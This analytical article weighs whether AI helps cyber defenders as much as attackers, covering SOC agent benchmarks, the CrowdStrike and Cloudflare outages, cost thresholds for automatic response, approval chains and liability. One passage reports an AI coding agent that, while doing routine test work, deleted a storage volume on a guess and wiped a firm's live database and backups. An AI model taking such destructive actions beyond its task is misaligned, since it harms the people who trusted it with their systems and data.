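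Asking the agent to check its own work made its decisions worse. One method of self-review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. One might expect this without a success signal, since the agent was mostly rereading the same evidence.

Tsegai and colleagues then redesigned the process. One agent investigates and commits to a conclusion, another challenges it, and a third decides. The agents can dismiss an alert only on positive evidence that it is harmless or after a sufficiently complete search. The share of missed attacks fell to 3.1%, and the agents passed 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14% before. All the tests used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so the gain came from the new procedure rather than a better model. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers tested the redesign on the same alerts that had exposed the original failures,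 and nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning.

Scores in other SOC benchmarks vary widely and depend heavily on how much of the answer the task reveals. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), which asks questions about security logs, the best model at the time earned an average reward of 0.606. In the competition that Kassianik and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 94% of the points with the logs and 50% without them, which suggests that it had seen some of the answers in training. Claude Fable 5's results are a better guide because it earned 88% with the logs but only 15% without them.

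Even so, a question about an intrusion reveals that there was one. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested agents without guiding questions. The agents received databases of 75,000 to 135,000 log records and had to find the malicious events. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. Newer models may well do better, but the missing questions probably explain much of the gap between 3.8% and 88%.

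Chona and colleagues built their benchmark as a training environment for reinforcement learning. They could score the agents because they had replayed recorded attacks and knew when each malicious event happened. *SIR-Bench* (2026) takes a similar approach to incident response. It says that the quality of an investigation "resists simple measurement", so it simulates attacks and has experts validate the findings that a good investigation should reach. Its 794 test cases come from 129 incident patterns.

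Developers can create a success signal for training an agent to detect intruders, but that signal is missing on a real network, where nobody has a list of which activity is malicious. A company can temporarily restore it by staging an attack on itself and checking whether its security operations centre (SOC) notices, but this tests only the techniques the company thought to stage.

### Which defensive work the premise covers

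The two uses of a success signal come apart in most defensive work, as the table shows.

| Work | Signal in training and tests | Signal in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a known flaw | Clear | Clear |
| Staying undetected | Clear if the test records what defenders saw | Poor |
| Finding flaws in one's own software | Clear once an exploit confirms the flaw | The same, but no signal for flaws still missed |
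| Patching a known flaw | Good, but expensive to build | Partial, because tests leave gaps |
| Detecting intruders | Good if researchers staged the attack | Poor when nothing turns up |
| Blocking traffic or closing routes | Good if the test includes both attacks and normal use | Lopsided |

The feedback in the last row is uneven because customers soon complain when a firewall rule cuts them off, but there is usually no visible sign when a rule prevents an attack. An agent that learned only from events on a live network would see the harm from its caution far more often than the benefits.

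The claim that attacks give AI a clearer sign of success therefore fits detection and prevention on live systems well, fits patching partly, and hardly applies to finding flaws before software goes live. Developers can train agents on staged attacks and tested patches, so the claim is a poor reason to expect AI to remain worse at defence in general, though a better reason to doubt that a defender can let an agent keep trying things on a live network until something works.

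Some of the research Chismon wants would give defenders proof where they now lack a clear sign of success. ITPro reports that one of his questions is whether AI could examine a program and show exactly which network connections the program could ever make. A defender who knew this could block every other connection and be sure beforehand that the program would keep working.

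## What a wrong defensive action costs

Chismon's second premise is that a failed defensive action harms the defender more than a failed attack harms the attacker. Martin reports two examples, a patch that takes down the VPN and a firewall rule that breaks a business function, and both are everyday risks for an IT department. If the VPN goes down, hundreds of staff working from home may be unable to reach their files, and the engineers who could fix it may be among them. A bad firewall rule can go unnoticed for longer. If it blocks a connection that the finance team uses once a quarter, nobody may notice until the quarter ends, by which time the engineer has made fifty other changes.

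Leaving a VPN unpatched is also risky, since attackers look for unpatched ones. The defender therefore has to weigh the damage from a wrong action against the damage from an attack.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches its customers' computers for attacks. The update contained rules for recognising new attack techniques, but it made Windows crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines grounded planes and businesses closed.

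CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that could refer to 21 pieces of information about activity on the computer, when the part of Falcon on the customer's machine supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier rule had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard accepts any value, so Falcon never had to read the 21st item. One of the rules CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July required a particular value there, and Falcon crashed when it tried to read an item that didn't exist. Because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

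CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule, and several earlier rules of the same type had worked on customers' machines. But all 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard in the 21st place, and the program that checks new rules was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 items. The company also released the update without a staged rollout, in which a few machines receive a change before the rest.

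The update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing it did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. Ten days after the update, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

The best-known estimate of the losses is $5.4 billion, from *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), a press release by Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages. The estimate covers the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, except Microsoft. Parametrix estimated that the outage hit 125 of them. Healthcare companies lost $1.9 billion, banks $1.1 billion and six airlines a combined $860 million or so, while manufacturers lost very little.

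The estimate counts only direct losses, which the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains as lost revenue and extra expenses. It leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and businesses based outside the United States, so the worldwide total was probably higher. But Parametrix published it only five days after the outage and produced it with a model rather than by adding up reported losses. Most of the cost fell on the companies themselves. Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of it, and Fortune (2024) reported two other estimates of insured losses, with a combined range of $300 million to $1.5 billion.

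Ciaran Martin puts the harm from the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya attacks at more than $10 billion. A single defensive mistake seems to have done damage on a similar scale to these notorious attacks, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different methods.

AI had no part in the fault. CrowdStrike's engineers write these rules, and the company distinguishes them from the AI in its product. The outage is therefore good evidence of how much damage a wrong defensive action can do, but not of how often an AI agent would take one.

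### Small changes on live systems

An outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, was closer to Chismon's firewall example. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were adjusting its web application firewall to protect customers from a critical vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the engineers rolled out the main change gradually. When they found that an internal testing tool did not support it, they made a second change to switch the tool off, using a system that reaches every server within seconds. The second change triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. For about 25 minutes, websites that accounted for roughly 28% of the company's web traffic returned errors.

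Less than three weeks earlier, another change meant to protect customers had led to an outage that Cloudflare says lasted about two hours and ten minutes.

In December the engineers were careful with the protective change, but a minor change they made alongside it caused the trouble. This is why proof of low risk, which Chismon says is still missing, matters so much.

An AI agent made a similar misjudgement at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* gives the founder's account. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been given routine work in a test environment and ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Nine seconds later the company had lost its live database and the backups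 stored with it. The hosting company, Railway, eventually recovered the data. Cursor is not a security tool, but a defensive agent with the same permissions could make the same mistake.

### When it pays to act without a person

These cases show that wrong actions can do a lot of damage, but they aren't enough to rule out letting a program act alone. That decision also depends on how often the program is right and how much damage it prevents when it is.

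Suppose a detection system raises an alert that is right with probability p. A program could respond at once, for instance by cutting a server off from the network. If the alert is right, this prevents a loss of L from the attack, and if it is wrong, the disruption causes damage of D.

1. The expected saving from acting is p × L.
2. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × D.
3. Acting is better than doing nothing if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × D.
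4. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > D / (L + D)

If L is £2 million and D is £200,000, the threshold is £200,000 divided by £2.2 million, or about 9%. The program could be wrong ten times for every time it was right and still break even. So automatic action can be worthwhile even if Chismon is right that a mistake is costly.

The threshold rises quickly as mistakes become more expensive. With L still at £2 million, it moves as follows.

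| Cost of a wrong action (D) | How likely the alert must be to be right |
|---|---|
| £20,000 | 1% |
| £200,000 | 9% |
| £2 million | 50% |
| £20 million | 91% |

Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that a mistaken response in industrial plants, medical settings or public services can cause as much disruption as the attackers would. Such systems belong in the third row. A hospital in that position should let a program act alone only if the alert is more likely to be right than wrong.

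### Why most alerts can be false

Even a very accurate detection system can fall short of a 9% threshold, because attacks are so rare compared with normal activity. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with an imaginary network of a couple of dozen users. The network produces a million log records a day, and 20 of them come from intrusions.

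Suppose that the system flags 99% of the malicious records and, by mistake, 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a day it raises:

- 20 × 0.99 = 19.8 real alerts
- 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

The share of alerts that are real is 19.8 / 1,019.8, or about 2%. This is well below the threshold, so automatic action is not worthwhile. If the false-positive rate is ten times lower, at 0.01%, there are only 100 false alerts and about 17% of alerts are real, which is enough to make automatic action worthwhile.

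The table uses the same illustrative values for L and D as before, and treats every alert as a separate decision.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Average result of acting on an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% | Loss of £157,000 |
| 0.02% | 200 | 9% | Roughly break-even |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% | Gain of £164,000 |

Better detection would barely help in the first row. If the system caught all 20 malicious records instead of 99% of them, about 2% of alerts would still be real. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for a detection system is its ability to suppress false alarms. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022) argued in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as real detections.

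Axelsson wanted a much lower false-positive rate than the one at which automatic action becomes worthwhile here. He was thinking of a human operator, and studies of power stations, mills and large ships suggested to him that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. A program keeps responding despite false alarms, so if mistakes do little enough harm, it can usefully act on alerts that a tired analyst would ignore.

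AI could also raise the share of real alerts by investigating each one before anyone acts. Suppose an agent checks the 1,020 alerts in the first row and confirms 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 18 real alerts and 50 false ones, so 26% are real, which is high enough to justify automatic action. But the agent also misses two records that the detector had correctly flagged. The gain also depends on the agent not repeating the detector's mistakes, which it might do if both rely on the same incomplete logs.

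### What the rule leaves out

The 20 malicious records in Axelsson's example come from only two intrusions, ten records each. A program that acted on every record separately would save at most £4 million, or £2 million per intrusion, while the 100 false alerts in the last row would cost £20 million. Axelsson avoids this problem by treating each group of ten records as one event. At the same false-positive rate, there would be about 10 false alarms and two real ones a day, and acting on them would again save more than it cost. Whether automation saves money can therefore depend on how a company groups its alerts.

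The rule also compares acting with doing nothing, when the usual alternative is to ask a person. People may decide better but take longer. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a live system offline "can still take an hour". Suppose that the person always decides correctly, but that a share w of the loss happens in the meantime. Acting at once is then better than waiting if:

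p > D / (w × L + D)

If the whole loss happens before the person decides, w is 1 and the threshold is still 9%. If only a tenth of the loss happens by then, the threshold is 50%. Faster attacks therefore strengthen the case for automatic defence even if detection doesn't improve. According to Help Net Security, an attack that uses AI agents can go from first access to data theft in minutes, which would put w close to 1 for a company that needs an hour to decide.

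A correct action can also be disruptive. In April 2026 Microsoft added a driver with a serious known vulnerability to a Windows blocklist. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that several backup products used the driver, and their customers could no longer open some of their backups properly. If acting costs D whether or not the alert is right, the threshold becomes D / L. In the main example it rises only from 9% to 10%, but for Ferguson's hospital it rises from 50% to 100%, so acting could never be better than not acting.

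The most serious omission is that the same mistake often occurs on many machines. In May 2026 an update to Defender, the anti-malware tool in Windows, caused it to quarantine two root certificates, which computers use in deciding which websites and programs to trust. Microsoft restored them with another update. Even if Defender is right about nearly everything else it flags, an average success rate doesn't reflect the risk of an error like this one, which can appear on every machine that installs the update.

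The cost per machine also rises when many fail at once. An IT department that can easily repair one laptop a day can't repair a thousand in one morning, and the business may have to close until they are fixed. A defender who estimates D from single failures will badly underestimate the cost of an outage like CrowdStrike's.

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both responded by limiting how far an error can spread. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of machines first and checks for problems before sending them to more. Cloudflare called its plan "Code Orange: Fail Small". Releasing rules in stages means that the last machines to receive them have to wait for protection that might be urgent.

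Attackers can also exploit an automatic response. If they learn that a certain kind of traffic makes a company disconnect its own customers, they can send that traffic. The value of p measured in a quiet month would then be far too high.

### What mistakes cost attackers

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs disputes the premise's claim about attackers, objecting that a careless agent can land its operator in prison. In his comments for Global Security Mag, he adds that attackers have to avoid attribution (being identified as the culprit), and he calls criminal liability "a real constraint on offensive autonomy".

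Attackers do avoid one large consequence of a wrong action, the damage to the system. If an agent crashes a server, the server's owner bears the loss, whether the agent belongs to the defender or the attacker. But a gang that wants a ransom may get nothing if its agent destroys the data it meant to sell back, and a spy whose agent causes a crash may lose access that took months to gain.

Exposure is harder to price, but a calculation like the one for defenders helps. Suppose a successful attack earns £100,000 and each attempt costs £10 in computing. Attempts are then profitable if more than 0.01% of them succeed. Suppose also that the attacker risks arrest and would count it as a loss of £1 million.

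| Chance of arrest per attempt | Cost per attempt | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | £10 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | £110 | 0.11% |
| 1 in 100 | £10,010 | 10% |

These figures are also invented. In the last row, the attacker has to be about as careful as the defender whose threshold was 9%, so Krell's objection holds. In the other rows, the attacker can fail nearly every time and still gain overall. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on how likely the police are to catch the attacker, which varies greatly from one attacker to another.

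It is strongest for criminals who live where the police can and will arrest them. An agent that works through thousands of targets overnight also leaves traces in thousands of places, and one careless trace may be enough to get its operator arrested.

Criminals beyond the reach of prosecution have little to lose if an investigator identifies them. Their own government won't arrest or extradite them, so they mainly risk losing servers and accounts that they can replace. Their choice of tools suggests that many attackers worry little about being noticed. Some use agentic offensive frameworks, which are software built for authorised testing that coordinates AI agents to probe systems. Help Net Security says that these tools currently "trade stealth for speed" and that both extortion gangs and state-sponsored groups use them.

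The same trade-off appears in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The security company Infrawatch found 10,848 services running ARTEX-like frameworks, although some may belong to legitimate testers, and finding a server does not identify the person behind it. The NCSC says the frameworks mostly exploit simple weaknesses such as default passwords and misconfigurations. An attacker caught doing this has not revealed a rare exploit, and so loses less than one caught in a more sophisticated attack. The agency advises defenders to set tripwires where no legitimate user would go, but these would be much less useful against agents that moved cautiously.

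States protect their hackers from arrest but still try to hide their involvement. NCSC's *International cyber agencies share fresh advice to defend against China-linked covert networks* (2026) reports that most China-linked groups are believed to disguise their attacks by routing them through networks of hijacked home routers and other devices. The agency sees this as an attempt to avoid accountability. These networks take effort to build and maintain, so exposure must matter to the groups that use them.

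However, the penalties can be slow and mild. In September 2024 the NCSC and its partners publicly named a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, as the manager of one such network. The British government did not sanction it until December 2025. Spies have more to fear from losing their access than from sanctions, so they have reason to supervise an AI agent closely even though nobody will arrest them.

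An attacker's mistake can also ruin the attack. WannaCry, which spread by itself from computer to computer, contained a kill switch. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) estimates that WannaCry reached between 3 and 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand, because the kill switch had been activated. The attackers lost most of their possible ransoms, but their own computers kept working. Chismon's distinction still holds here, because losing a possible gain is different from damaging a system one depends on.

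Krell sees the defender's problem as one of governance, which organisations can reduce by testing changes and preparing ways to undo them. The Cloudflare outage supports this remedy. Traffic returned to normal within about a minute of Cloudflare's engineers reversing their change, whereas many of CrowdStrike's customers had to repair their machines by hand. But Krell understates the defender's risk when he describes it as an outage review, discipline or a lawsuit, since the CrowdStrike outage cost billions of dollars whatever happened to the engineers.

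## Why organisations want a person to approve defensive actions

According to Martin, Chismon's third premise is that a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it. There is good evidence that many organisations require this, but it is less clear that they need to.

### Flake's maxim

Chismon started from a maxim by Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems." A problem is political in this sense if people within an organisation have to agree before anyone can solve it. An engineer may know how to fix a security hole in an old server. But the sales team takes orders through that server, the finance director controls the budget for replacing it, and the supplier may refuse to support it if anyone alters it. Any of them can block the repair, even if they don't understand the security problem.

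The need for agreement doesn't explain all of the defenders' disadvantage. Criminal gangs also have to agree on things, such as how to divide a ransom, and some defensive problems are hard for purely technical reasons. For example, coding agents stopped a crash without fixing its cause, even though no manager had prevented them from fixing it.

The maxim does fit Chismon's example of setting up a SOC, which starts with legal terms and policies. Logs may show when staff log in and which websites they visit, so lawyers and staff representatives may want a say in who reads them. Such an agreement lets analysts look at copies of the data, but it doesn't let them change the live system. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped WannaCry and writes as MalwareTech, says that in many organisations the SOC has no direct control over repairs.

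Hutchins also thinks executives often avoid hardening because they expect it to be slow, expensive and disruptive. Some prefer to buy security products because this requires less of other departments. They then switch on every alert and leave the SOC to deal with the results.

### From alert to fix

According to Hutchins, analysts triage an alert (decide whether it is real and how serious it is) and raise an incident, which other teams then review before anyone removes the intruder. This can involve many people. Suppose a retailer's detection software reports that someone has copied the passwords stored on an employee's laptop. One password belongs to an account that a program uses to send orders from the website to the warehouse. The retailer needs to lock the account, then replace the password everywhere it is used.

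| Step | What has to happen | Who can refuse or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The software reports the copying | The team that manages alerts, which may have switched this one off because it was too frequent |
| Triage | An analyst decides that the alert is real | The analyst, who may take it for a false positive or have 50 others to read first |
| Incident declaration | An incident manager calls in other teams | The manager, who may want more evidence before waking people up |
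| Approval | The head of warehouse systems agrees to lock the account | The head of warehouse systems, because orders will stop |
| Testing | Engineers find every program that uses the password and try the new one on a copy of the system | The engineers, if a program fails or they have no copy to test on |
| Rollout | The operations team changes the password on the live system | The operations team, which may insist on waiting until night |

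If each of the six steps has a 90% chance of going through without delay, and the delays are independent, the chance that all six do is about 53% (0.9⁶).

Yet each refusal could be reasonable. The head of warehouse systems may know that a second program uses the same account once a month, or that the day's orders include medicines. Such facts may not be recorded anywhere, so an agent would not find them even if it read every log. The best argument for requiring a person's approval is that asking the system's owner can provide information as well as permission.

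Hutchins says that organisations often fail to change stolen passwords because they fear disrupting the people or software using them. The security operations centre may then wipe the infected laptop, unaware that the intruder has already used a password from it to reach another machine.

### What approval costs in time

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine or account to another. CrowdStrike's average for criminal intruders in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest breakout it recorded took 27 seconds. Hutchins points out that the average had been falling steadily since before the first mass-market AI chatbots, and he expects it has fallen further since. He contrasts breakout time with the steps from alert to repair, which can take days.

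He argues that faster AI triage doesn't solve this problem. If the repair takes 30 minutes and the intruder needs 29, the intruder wins even if the SOC responds within milliseconds. He says ransomware often strikes after the SOC has declared a critical incident but before the rest of the organisation has begun to act.

The retailer's case shows how much AI triage would change. The table covers only the emergency steps, disconnecting the laptop and locking the account. The hour for approval is based on Florian Roth's remark that deciding to take a live system offline can take that long. The other times are invented.

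| Minutes spent on | Current process | With AI triage | With approval in advance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Declaring an incident | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Owner's approval | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Disconnecting and locking | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 76 | 25 | 6 |

AI triage on its own saves 19 minutes, which still leaves the retailer far behind the average intruder. If the owner has approved the action in advance, AI triage cuts the total from 25 minutes to 6, which would be fast enough to stop many intruders who are faster than average. So Hutchins is right that organisations should deal with approval first, but AI triage becomes more useful after that. He accepts that any gain in the SOC's speed would help if the SOC stayed accurate. None of these processes would stop a 27-second breakout, which would require a fully automatic response or hardening.

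Hutchins's comparison has some weaknesses. He cites no survey for his claim that repairs can take days, and the breakout figures come from a company that sells protection against intruders. Defenders can also still catch an intruder who has broken out to a second machine, though it takes more work.

Other evidence supports the official's point about approval. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, based a draft strategy partly on a private briefing with more than 800 heads of security, some of whose organisations had been attacked using AI agents. The alliance concluded that the hardest gaps for defenders are organisational, Help Net Security reports. Its examples include approval chains that still need human sign-off, response teams built for one incident at a time, and purchasing rules that prevent a company from adopting a new defence within two to four weeks.

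Patching usually takes longer than locking an account, and the Five Eyes agencies warned in June that defenders have less time to patch than they used to. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in. Jones (2026), of the security company Darktrace, says that exploitation often begins before a vulnerability has an entry in the public catalogue. Faster approval of patches can't help if the supplier hasn't written one yet, but faster approval to disconnect the affected system could.

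Many attackers still use older flaws. The UK NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November 2026, covers 337 incidents in which the agency gave support. According to *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), a summary by the technology trade body techUK, even state-linked intruders often used vulnerabilities that victims could have patched in time. Slow approval is probably only part of the reason, because the review also cites years of postponed security spending as a cause.

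Approval also limits how many patches an organisation can install. Suppose a company's change board, the group that approves changes to live systems, meets once a week and can consider 30 patches. If 25 arrive each week, the board keeps up, and a patch waits three and a half days on average before the board sees it. If AI helps software makers find more flaws and 40 patches arrive each week, the backlog grows by ten a week and after 12 weeks reaches 120 patches, or four weeks' work. The summer's record rate of patching makes this a realistic worry. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive raised it about Cyber Shield, asking in Professional Security whether anyone would act on the findings of a large-scale vulnerability scanner.

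### The digital divide

These delays don't affect every organisation equally. The NCSC warned of an AI "digital divide" in its annual review. According to techUK's summary, the NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence, while those with old technology and little money will fall behind and become more attractive targets.

The owner of a ten-person firm can approve a change immediately, but may have nobody who can judge whether it is safe and no spare system to test it on. The owner then has to trust the tool or do without it. techUK notes that AI could narrow the divide by giving such firms protection they could never afford before. That would work only if they could rely on the supplier's judgement in place of their own.

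The British government has announced a £2.4 million fund that takes 75% off the price of a new Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic protections, for small and medium-sized businesses. This should help with the weaknesses attackers use most, but it won't provide staff to assess a firewall change that an agent proposes overnight.

ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026) reports that the energy sector relies on many old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet. In the article, Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell says older operational systems may be hard to patch or unable to run modern security controls. Installing a patch in a factory may mean stopping a production line, in which case the plant manager has to agree and may allow it only during a planned shutdown.

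Richard Horne said in his speech that far too many British organisations had got away with "doing tech on the cheap" for decades, which gives one reason for these refusals. If someone decided years ago not to replace a fragile system, a manager who now refuses to patch it may be making a sensible decision. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, which previewed the speech, does not report Horne saying anything directly about approval.

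### Approving actions in advance

Jacob Krell thinks organisations can remove much of this friction. In his comments for Global Security Mag, he proposes "pre-approved classes of low-risk, reversible actions", with a clear owner for each system, reliable automatic checks and a tested way of undoing the change. A person would still approve anything with broad or uncertain effects. At the retailer, the head of warehouse systems would agree in advance that the SOC may lock the account whenever someone copies its password. They could also agree how quickly the SOC must restore it.

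Hutchins likewise wants software to disconnect the machine and lock the account at once when an alert is of a kind that is rarely false, such as one for copied passwords. He argues that a company can reconnect a laptop but can't undo a ransomware attack on its network. He says nearly every product for protecting individual computers can already respond this way without generative AI.

Organisations already let suppliers make some changes without asking. By using CrowdStrike's product, airlines and banks had accepted some kinds of update in advance, so nobody there had specifically approved the faulty one that disrupted them in July 2024. Even before AI agents, then, a person did not weigh every defensive action. The outage also shows the danger of approving a whole class of changes in advance, because customers then depend on the supplier's tests.

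Lydia Zhang, president of the security company Ridge Security, agrees with Krell that the larger challenge is now organisational. She says her company combined a testing tool with a coding agent and cut an organisation's critical vulnerabilities from ten to none in four runs. But this was a supplier's demonstration, and it doesn't show how long an ordinary customer would take to approve four rounds of changes to a live system.

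Advance approval still involves office politics, because somebody has to persuade the head of warehouse systems, who may be more reluctant to accept every future lock than a single urgent one. Krell's proposal fits Chismon's argument better than it first seems to, since both men want organisations to settle these disagreements before an attack. As ITPro reports, Chismon's examples of SOCs and security testing also rely on work done in advance.

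The NCSC does not expect people to approve every action forever. Its plan for Cyber Shield, by deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh, describes agents that would find weaknesses and defend against them, in Computer Weekly's words, "without necessarily needing human intervention".

Approving each action can also become a formality. If an agent proposes 240 changes in an eight-hour shift, the person responsible has two minutes for each and will probably accept most of them without much thought, leaving the organisation with someone to blame but little human judgement. The Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (2026), an account of a discussion among company lawyers, recommends dividing an agent's work into stages, each with a limited scope and a defined checkpoint.

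### Who answers for the agent

Approving a class of actions delegates the authority to act, but a person is still accountable for explaining what happened and accepting the consequences. That person is whoever approved the class, rather than whoever would have approved each action.

The NCSC's advice on agents is consistent with this. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that organisations should decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The Legal 500 adds that an agent needs a named human owner and a clear point at which it must stop and ask, and compares this with giving an employee authority to sign contracts.

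Moving accountability could also improve decisions, because a person who approves single actions may have the wrong incentives. Chismon's remark that a board can't shout at an attacker suggests why. Take the earlier example, in which an attack costs £2 million (L), a wrong action costs £200,000 (D), and acting pays if the alert is more than 9% likely to be right. Suppose that a manager expects full blame for an outage they approved, but only a tenth of the blame for an attack they failed to stop. The manager will then act only if:

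p > D / (0.1 × L + D) = £200,000 / £400,000 = 50%

This manager rejects every action on an alert that is between 9% and 50% likely to be right, although on average each would save the company money. Human approval prevents some expensive mistakes but causes others. When an action is rejected, nobody can be blamed for an outage it might have caused.

A board answers for both kinds of loss, so it is better placed to set the rule. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly says that business leaders should decide with the security team what to delegate to agents. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, has said he wants boardrooms to discuss cyber security instead of leaving it to middle management, according to Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026).

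The board would then have to accept the consequences of its rule, including the many mistakes that a threshold of 9% allows. If it punishes a manager for the first mistake, other managers will soon withdraw their approval. The board could still fairly blame somebody for writing a careless rule, or for leaving the rule in force after the system had changed.

### Who pays for an outage

The person who answers to the board is rarely the one who is legally liable for the damage. Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security company Xcape, argued in Global Security Mag that liability should depend on control, causation, intent and duty of care. If the retailer's agent locked the wrong accounts and stopped all orders for a day, the retailer would be responsible if it had given the agent excessive powers and too little supervision. A contractor would be responsible if it had installed the agent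 unsafely, and the model's developer if the agent had a defect the developer should have foreseen. Several of them might share the loss.

McFarlane was describing what the law should do. But one part of his view is widely accepted, that an organisation can't escape responsibility by blaming its agent. Werner, who works for the security company Trend Micro, points out in *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that nobody would accept that excuse from a bank whose fraud-detection algorithm had frozen every customer's account. He was writing about an AI model that attacked another company, but his example is closer to a defensive agent going wrong.

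How courts would divide the loss is much less certain. The Legal 500 describes liability for agents' conduct as contested. It cites Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent, in which a US appeals court overturned a preliminary injunction in August 2026. The dispute shows that it is unsettled whether the user or the agent is "accessing" a computer system. A company's own defensive agent would normally have permission to be on the system, so a dispute about an outage would more likely depend on contracts and negligence.

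Contracts may leave most of the loss with the defender. Suppose the retailer loses £2 million and its contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, or £100,000. Unless the limit fails in court or an insurer pays, the retailer bears the other £1.9 million. The Legal 500 warns that many insurance policies neither include nor exclude losses caused by AI, so payment may depend on how the parties describe the claim afterwards. Some insurers already ask about controls on AI and adjust premiums or coverage limits according to the answers. That gives a company a financial reason to keep records of who approved what, even if nobody approved each action individually.

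Cyber Shield could complicate the question further. According to techUK, the NCSC will provide the platform and intelligence, while security companies and the open-source community build and run the agents. If an agent acted on faulty intelligence and disconnected a hospital, the hospital, the agent's operator and the state could each have played a part. The British government plans to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on a Law Commission review of product liability in England and Wales. The consultation could leave this case unresolved, because a defensive agent may cause an outage by mistake when there has been no breach.

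## Which defensive actions AI could take alone

Chismon's post offers a framework for deciding which actions are safe enough for an organisation to approve in advance. It rates each action on five factors, which Donald McFarlane, in his comments for Global Security Mag, calls potency, scope, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability. Martin lists the same five in plainer words: impact, reach, criticality, predictability and reversibility. McFarlane's wording is probably closer to the post's, since a commentator is unlikely to have invented the phrase "rollout confidence".

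### The five factors

Neither account defines the factors, but their names suggest these meanings:

- Potency (impact) is how much the action changes each thing it touches. Cutting off a suspicious connection is more potent than slowing it down.
- Scope (reach) is how many machines, accounts or people the action touches.
- Criticality is how much the organisation depends on them.
- Rollout confidence (predictability) is how sure the defender can be beforehand of what the action will do.
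- Recoverability (reversibility) is how quickly and completely the defender can undo it.

Potency and criticality are easy to confuse. Switching off a server is equally potent whether it holds the canteen menu or a hospital's prescriptions, but the prescriptions are far more critical. Potency also differs from scope. Deleting one employee's mailbox is potent but narrow, while adding a warning banner to everybody's email is broad but not potent. An action can also be predictable without being recoverable. Wiping a laptop has a predictable effect but can't be undone without a backup. The effect of a new spam filter is harder to predict, but the filter is very easy to switch off.

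Potency, scope and criticality together determine how much damage a wrong action does. Rollout confidence concerns how likely the damage is, and recoverability concerns how long it lasts. The framework therefore covers the possible harm from acting, which is one side of the threshold rule. It leaves out the damage from an attack that the action might prevent and the chance that the alert is right, so an action it rates as risky may still be the best one available.

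### Six actions compared

The ratings below are illustrative and assume a medium-sized company. Each rating shows how much risk a factor adds, so "low" under rollout confidence means the result is easy to predict.

| Action | Potency | Scope | Criticality | Rollout confidence | Recoverability | Could AI act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising threat reports | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Yes |
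| Blocking a known malicious domain | Low | High | Low | Low | Low | Yes |
| Isolating one laptop | High | Low | Low | Low | Low | Usually |
| Disabling an administrator's account | High | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Only if another administrator can restore it |
| Changing a firewall rule | Medium | High | High | High | Medium | No |
| Patching an internet-facing VPN | Medium | High | High | Medium | High | No |

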